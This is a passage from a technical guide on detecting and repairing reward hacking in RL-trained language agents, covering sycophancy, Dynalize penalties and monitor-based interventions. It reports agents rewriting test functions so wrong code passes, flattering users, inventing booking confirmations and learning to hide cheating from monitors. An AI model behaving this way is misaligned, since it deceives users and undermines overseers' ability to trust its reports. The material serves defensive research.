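Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy before release, although OpenAI had written that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. They also report that OpenAI's teams later attributed the sycophancy to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked, but they don't describe how the teams tested this.

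According to their account, the late-March version that OpenAI rolled back to was itself one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic. A test that compared the April version only with its predecessor would have missed any flattery the two shared. A developer should therefore also compare each checkpoint with an older, fixed version, for the same reason it keeps an anchor set.

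For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main model scored 0.052 on a fixed sycophancy test, down from GPT-4o's 0.145. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The A/B figures are more useful, since a fixed test may resemble what the model trained on. But using sycophancy scores as a reward makes them less independent as a warning, and OpenAI would need other signs to detect flattery that its grader doesn't recognise.

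OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that at least 13 lawsuits allege the model harmed people, but adds that such associations don't by themselves establish a cause. The lawsuits concern the model's use over a much longer period than the few days the April update was live, so we can't tell from them what the added reward signal did.

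### Predicting when exploitation will take over

Monitoring detects exploitation once it has begun. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tries to predict it before a run starts, defining its onset as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts exploit the reward. A forecast is useful partly because adding a monitor to the reward may teach a model to hide the exploit.

The models wrote solutions to programming problems. In the main experiments, the instructions named the function that would evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but did not show its code. A model could earn the full reward by solving the problem or by writing its own run_tests() that accepted a wrong solution.

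SimHack doesn't simulate the model's parameters. For each problem, it keeps the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, an exploit or something else. It draws a batch of attempts from these probabilities and updates them roughly according to

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β.

The factor α strengthens or weakens what the model already tends to do, and β adds the influence of attempts at other problems. Both depend on the batch just drawn. Deng and colleagues estimated α and β from ten complete training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then simulated eight training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. The set-ups differed in the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. Each simulation started with the rate at which the larger model exploited the reward before training.

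For comparison, they trained the larger model ten times with each set-up. SimHack's predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, and its ranking of the set-ups correlated at 0.85 with the real ranking. Predicting from five real runs of the same set-up was worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varied so much between runs.

These averages slightly understate the errors. For one set-up with a low learning rate, both methods had an error of zero. This would happen if exploitation never took over, because Deng and colleagues then record the last step as the onset. Without that set-up, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. SimHack was also barely better than the five real runs at predicting the early end of the range (the step before which a fifth of runs go wrong), which is the figure a cautious developer would want most.

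How often a model exploited the reward before training did not determine when exploitation took over during training. Exploitation took over earlier when training started with easy problems than with many other orders. It also took over earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem, probably because a rare exploit then had more chances to appear and be reinforced. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four new orders of problems. In real runs, these orders delayed the onset of exploitation by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders.

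The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so the method saves computation when a developer wants to compare more than about three set-ups. It is unknown whether the method would work for conversations, because all the data come from programming problems, where a program can label each attempt as an exploit or not. A program could label false confirmations similarly from the tool log, but flattery has no such clear boundary. The definition of onset also doesn't suit targeting, because an agent that exploits only 2% of its users will never have exploits in half of all attempts. A developer would have to predict the onset separately for each type of user.

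### What to check next

Most of these signs have more than one possible cause, so the table pairs each with the check most likely to identify it.

| Sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The training score rises while the second judge's falls | The agent exploits a habit of the training grader | Have people compare replies from the two checkpoints, with the tool log |
| Success falls only with the second customer | The agent relies on the training simulator's habits | Read the failed conversations and try a third customer |
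| Satisfaction rises while an unrewarded outcome check falls | False claims, or more reward for manner than for work | Compare the agent's claims with the tool log |
| Length, praise or farewells increase | The grader favours that feature | Measure its uplift, then remove it and score again |
| The training score jumps within a few steps | The agent has found a new exploit | Read the highest-scoring conversations from before and after the jump |
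| Most attempts tie near the top of the scale | The grader can no longer separate them | Have people rank some tied attempts |
| Results for one type of user diverge from the rest | Targeting, or a task that suits that type badly | Repeat the same requests with different profiles |
| The measures look good but readers are uneasy | A fault that no measure covers | Pause, collect examples and build a test for the fault |

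## Repairing the reward when it has failed

Once the satisfaction score no longer reflects the quality of the service, a developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint, penalise the behaviour that earned the undeserved score, retrain the grader, change what the grader can see, or replace the score. These options are listed roughly from least to most effort. An easy repair is worth trying only if it can address the cause. For example, penalising flattering phrases won't help if the grader can't tell whether the table exists.

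### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Returning to an earlier checkpoint discards only the training done since then. In the counselling experiment described below, an agent's quality reached 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 6, then fell to 3.37 by the end of the run. Returning to the best checkpoint would have reversed that decline in minutes.

If the developer returns to the checkpoint with the best average score, the reward will still be faulty, so further training will probably bring the same decline. That checkpoint can also come after the harm has begun. The developer should therefore return to the last checkpoint at which the particular fault in the model's behavior was no more common than in the starting model. In repeated rounds of training, Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results by restarting from the original model.

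Sometimes no clean checkpoint exists, because the example conversations that the agent first learned to imitate already contained the fault. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 14-billion-parameter model learned from 605 demonstrations of reward hacking, mixed with harmless examples. On tasks that invited cheating, it scored 63.5 out of 100 for hacking, compared with 20.9 for the base model. Deleting 151 of the demonstrations made no difference, but replacing them with good-faith answers lowered the score by 21 points.

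Deleting bad conversations can work if all of them are removed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a number puzzle in which a model can cheat by altering the test that checks its answer. When the researchers removed every cheating example before reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero throughout the run. A developer who can find only some of the bad conversations should therefore rewrite the ones they find instead of deleting them.

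### Penalising habits as they appear

Afonso Baldo and colleagues developed a method called Dynalize, which looks for exploits during training and adds a penalty for each one it finds. They describe it in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. A conventional reward model still supplies the main score. The reward for a reply is

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of active penalties the reply triggers.

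Suppose one counselling reply scores 1.6 but opens with filler and asks two questions at once, while a plainer reply scores 1.0. Subtracting half a point for each habit lowers the first reply's reward to 0.6, so training favours the second. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a half-point advantage corresponds to a 62% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring reply. A penalised habit therefore increases the reward only if the reward model predicts that people would prefer a reply with the habit to an otherwise equal reply more than 62% of the time.

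Every five training steps, a large language model (GLM 5.2) reads 32 of the agent's recent replies, two from each of 16 groups. It also sees each reply's score and whether that score is above the group's average, and it looks for flaws in the replies that training is about to reinforce. It can add at most one penalty each time, and only for a flaw it finds in at least two groups. A second pass rejects candidates that an existing penalty already covers. A smaller judge then checks every new reply against the whole list. The program retires a penalty when replies stop triggering it. All this happens in the background, so training doesn't wait for new penalties.

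Baldo and colleagues tested the method on an agent with 35 billion parameters over 200 steps. For counselling, they used a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' annotations. They measured quality with the MindEval benchmark, in which the agent holds ten-turn conversations with 50 simulated patients and a judge rates it on five criteria. For creative writing, they used a reward model trained on people's preferences between stories, and a separate benchmark that scored the agent's stories from 0 to 100.

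| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The reward model's score kept rising in the runs without penalties, while the benchmark scores fell. Agents trained with penalties got lower scores from the reward model but did better on both benchmarks, and their final results beat even the best checkpoint from the runs without penalties. Their benchmark scores still fell slightly from their peaks.

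The habits were often trivial. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it grew the same way until a penalty targeted that habit. The unpenalised agent eventually used the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning texts that mentioned the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

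Other habits mattered more to the patient. The agent told people what they had realised before they had said so, lectured them unprompted, and offered lists of options. When one patient said that irritation had taken over, the unpenalised agent recapped the week, proposed three exercises and asked what seemed workable, while the penalised agent asked what that had looked like. At the end of training, more than 90% of the unpenalised agent's replies showed at least one of the twenty habits Dynalize had found.

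Much of the benefit of the penalties was in style. Late in training, the penalised agent averaged 3.66 on the criterion for natural, unformulaic communication, while the unpenalised agent averaged 2.52. On the other four criteria, the penalised agent averaged 3.89 and the unpenalised agent 3.60. The unpenalised agent's best checkpoint averaged 3.79 on those four, so reverting to it would have recovered most of that difference without penalties.

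In the run on whole conversations with a simulated patient, mentioned in the section on optimisation, the reward model might have marked down a fourth "Okay" because it could see the first three. Seeing the earlier replies didn't prevent quality from declining, but adding penalties kept it high. These penalties take half a point off a conversation once for each habit, however many replies show it, so an agent that has asked one stacked question can ask three more without losing more points. Penalising each offending reply would make the repeats lose points too.

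### What the penalties can miss

The counselling comparison used one run with penalties and one without, and outsiders can't repeat it because the reward model is proprietary and the conversations are private. GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties, played MindEval's patients and judged the results. Two other judges rescored the same conversations and found similar or larger advantages for Dynalize, so favouritism by one judge is unlikely to explain the result. But a benchmark with simulated patients measures quality only indirectly, and no real patient rated either agent.

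Five of the twenty penalties describe some kind of unrequested explanation, despite the check for duplicates. If all five were active at once, a single lecture could be penalized 2.5 points, five times the intended amount.

Rare faults would go unpenalised for longer. If the agent gives harmful replies to the 2% of users who are susceptible, the chance that at least two of the 16 groups involve such a user is 4%, so the fault would take about 125 training steps on average to qualify for a penalty. The proposer would also have to recognise the fault, and it would need the tool log to recognise a false confirmation.

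The judge that applies the penalties can also fail. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on programming tasks with a judge that penalised cheating. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training as the model learned to write cheating answers that looked innocent. Accuracy also fell by 30% to 34% for three judges that the model had never trained against, so replacing the judge afterwards would have helped little.

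All the judges performed about equally well before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy. Simulated judges that made random mistakes 30% of the time did at least as well as real judges with higher measured accuracy, because an agent can't learn to exploit mistakes that follow no pattern.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to a medical chat in which patients suggested their own diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for agreeing with a mistaken patient, and it learned to agree with patients too often. An ordinary penalty judge helped somewhat. A stronger judge, a lower threshold for penalties and easier questions together cut the rate of false agreement by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the half-point reward, and answers stayed just as accurate. This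 is encouraging for developers who want to penalise flattery, but each of these questions had a correct answer that showed when agreement was wrong, and a quarrel between friends has no such answer.

The size of the penalty matters too. If the developer can measure the exploited features separately, *IR³* (2026) proposes removing them from the reward, subtracting them, or capping how much the agent may use them. With a cap, the penalty automatically grows while the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks afterwards. A cap suits habits that are harmless in moderation, such as opening with "Okay", but would be a poor choice for lies.

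### Retraining the grader

Baldo and colleagues also used Dynalize's list of habits to build a better reward model. They took high-scoring replies that triggered no penalty and paired each with a reply to the same message that triggered at least one. This produced about 15,000 new comparisons, which they added to the original 30,000 or so before retraining the reward model.

An agent trained against the new model went through the same rise and fall. Dynalize found fifteen exploits in this run, and Baldo and colleagues describe them as mostly different from the earlier ones. In one new exploit, the agent ended some conversations with a single curt word, perhaps because so many of the new comparisons had favoured brevity. But stacked questions, needless restatement and multiple-choice questions appear on both lists, so retraining didn't fully remove even the habits it had targeted. The two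 reward models were almost equally accurate on a test set of comparisons, at 78.5% and 78.6%, so comparing their accuracy wouldn't have revealed the new exploits or the remaining old ones.

Retraining may still be useful despite this result. *Cooper* and *J-Zero* did better by updating the reward model throughout training, whereas here a single correction had to last for a whole run.

A developer may be able to correct a small part of the reward instead of relearning all of it. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Logan Mondal Bhamidipaty and Emma Brunskill propose this in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They start from a reward that a person has written by hand and add a correction g:

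repaired reward = original reward + g.

For example, one of their simulated tasks rewards self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic. The cars learn to block a slip road, which keeps traffic on the motorway moving fast and leaves everyone else waiting. The method compares this behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an imitation of ordinary drivers, and asks which is better. It then fits g by minimising

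misfit to the preferences + λ₁ × (g on pairs the original reward ranked correctly)² + λ₂ × (g on the better member of pairs it ranked wrongly)².

The second term keeps the reward unchanged where it was already right. The third discourages fixing a wrong ranking by raising the better behaviour's reward, so most of the correction comes from lowering the reward of the worse one. The agent then trains on the repaired reward, and the cycle repeats.

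On four tasks (traffic, lockdown policy, insulin dosing and a toy world of tomato plants), the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. It needed between 361 and 6,241 comparisons per cycle. A program generated these comparisons from the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with real people's judgements.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing from one cycle to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. In outline, if the reference were better, the comparisons would show it, a reward fitted to them would score the reference higher, and training would have changed the policy. The proof requires error-free preferences that depend on how far each behaviour falls short of the best possible one, a comparison for every pair of behaviours the two policies might produce,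 and training that finds the best policy for each repaired reward. The result doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing, or that it will end up much better than the reference.

No booking agent could meet these conditions, because it can produce far too many conversations to compare and people disagree about which are better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that language models usually start from a good policy, so a KL penalty can help, whereas their method is meant for tasks without a good starting policy. The learned correction may also be exploitable. In the insulin task, performance eventually deteriorated when training ran longer than in the repair cycles.

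The choice of comparisons does carry over. A developer could pair the failing agent's conversations with those of its starting model on the same tasks, then show raters the tool logs and ask which conversation served the customer better. Raters would then spend their time mostly on what training has changed.

### Changing what the grader sees, or replacing the score

If the raters lacked a crucial fact, the developer has to give the grader the tool log or let it rate after the outcome is known, as in Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation. Most of the effort goes into building a way to supply the facts and then collecting new ratings that use them.

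Sometimes a grader's input includes information that skews its scores. In the experiment with validation-seekers, an outside judge still rewarded agreement, probably because it was shown the user's happy replies. Hiding those replies from the judge would be an easy variation to test.

Changing the grader is also the wrong repair if the simulator caused the fault. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in what gets rewarded from gaps in the training environment, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. If an agent has stopped waiting for the customer to agree, for example, the repair is to add simulated customers who sometimes refuse.

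Replacing the score altogether is the most disruptive repair. An outcome check requires new tasks, and new results can't be compared with those from the old score. Replacing the score makes sense when informed people disagree with it across many kinds of conversation, or when the task leaves a record that the developer had ignored.

### Does patching only chase symptoms?

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, argues that the form of the reward has to change. In its example, an agent earned separate points for correct answers and for desirable behaviour, and late in training its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The book says that adjusting the weights on the two scores "just relocates the hack", and instead recommends a gate that gives points for behaviour only when the answer is correct.

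Penalising one hack can also lead a model to switch to another. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained a model on the Countdown-Code puzzle with a penalty for one of three kinds of cheating. The model stopped cheating in that way entirely but cheated in another way on about 26% of attempts. A developer who monitored only the penalised kind would have thought the problem solved. In a toy version, a model that lost points for adding "actually" to its answers learned to add "indeed" instead.

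*Countdown-Code* reaches the opposite conclusion from the same puzzle. With its penalties, the model's real success recovered and kept improving. The benefit also carried over to other programming tasks, where cheating fell from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another. The two results are consistent because the *Countdown-Code* penalties required access to the true reward or knowledge of whether the model had cheated, while Ward and colleagues' monitor could not detect two of the three cheating methods. Ward and colleagues chose their environments to produce this failure and did not measure how often it happens in practice.

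A penalty's effect therefore depends on how much of the misbehaviour the developer can detect. Dynalize adds penalties during training to widen that coverage. It added eleven in the first hundred steps of the counselling run and nine in the second hundred, so new exploits were still appearing almost as fast as before. Quality stayed high while this continued, and each penalty took little effort to add, though critics of patching can fairly say that the work never finishes.

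Changing the objective may not end the repair work either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes from simple grid-world tests that such failures follow from optimising any stand-in for the real goal. A replacement score is usually another stand-in. Baldo and colleagues add that a reward model trained on people's preferences can capture qualities that nobody knows how to write down, which are lost if a developer replaces the model with a list of rules.

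Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, uses an imperfect monitor without putting it in the reward. It adds two small sets of parameters to the model. When the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only one of the sets, always the same one, and the developers remove that set at the end. Flagged attempts lose no reward, so hiding cheating from the monitor doesn't increase the model's reward. On the puzzle, removing the set brought all kinds of cheating close to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. In other tests, GRAFT sometimes lost more real performance than a penalty did. The reinforcement-learning experiments used single replies and simple rule-based monitors, so its value for conversations is unknown.

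Patching the reward works better when the problem is a habit that informed people can recognise and name, such as asking several questions at once. If the grader lacks the facts, or each penalty only produces a new version of the same deception, the developer should change the objective.

### Repairing the booking agent

Suppose the restaurant assistant has trained for 160 steps on customer satisfaction, and the average rating has risen throughout. A program that compares the assistant's messages with the tool log finds more and more invented confirmation numbers. The developer runs the saved checkpoints on 200 tasks in which the booking tool always fails. The starting model falsely tells the customer that a table is booked in 1% of them, and the rate rises to 2% at step 40, 9% at step 60, 52% at step 100 and 95% at step 160.

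To find the cause, the developer shows people 100 pairs of replies to the same failed booking, each pair containing a false confirmation and an honest reply. Without the tool log, most people prefer the false confirmation, as the simulated customer does. With the log, nearly all prefer the honest reply. The simulated customer's preferences are therefore ordinary, but it lacks the information that the booking failed, so retraining it on more comparisons without the log would waste money.

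Subtracting a full point when the agent invents a confirmation is the obvious fix, but it may not be enough. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter out such lies, their agent learned to talk customers out of booking. The table compares the penalty with the stricter gate from the section on flattery, which rewards satisfaction after a tool error only if the agent has disclosed the error.

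| Reply after a tool error | Satisfaction alone | With the penalty | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a false booking | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Talks the customer out of booking | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Admits the error | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Admits the error and gives the restaurant's number | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The developer chooses the gate over the penalty because the gate gives the most helpful honest reply the highest reward, while the penalty leaves the highest reward for evasion. The developer also gives a capable judge the tool log.

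The developer also returns the agent to its step 40 checkpoint, where nearly every group of eight attempts at a failed booking contains honest replies to reinforce. At step 160, all eight attempts would be lies in 66% of groups. The gate would give every attempt in those groups zero reward, so the agent would learn nothing from them. Before training resumes, people with access to the log repeat the pressure test on tasks where the tool fails, to check whether a vague half-sentence can get past the judge.

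The count of invented confirmation numbers stays out of the reward, so it can still be used to detect lying. The gate should become harder to exploit as the agent improves. Once the agent has learned to include the restaurant's phone number when it admits that a booking failed, lying earns more reward on average only if the judge misses more than two thirds of lies. The threshold calculated earlier, for an admission without the phone number, was 44%.
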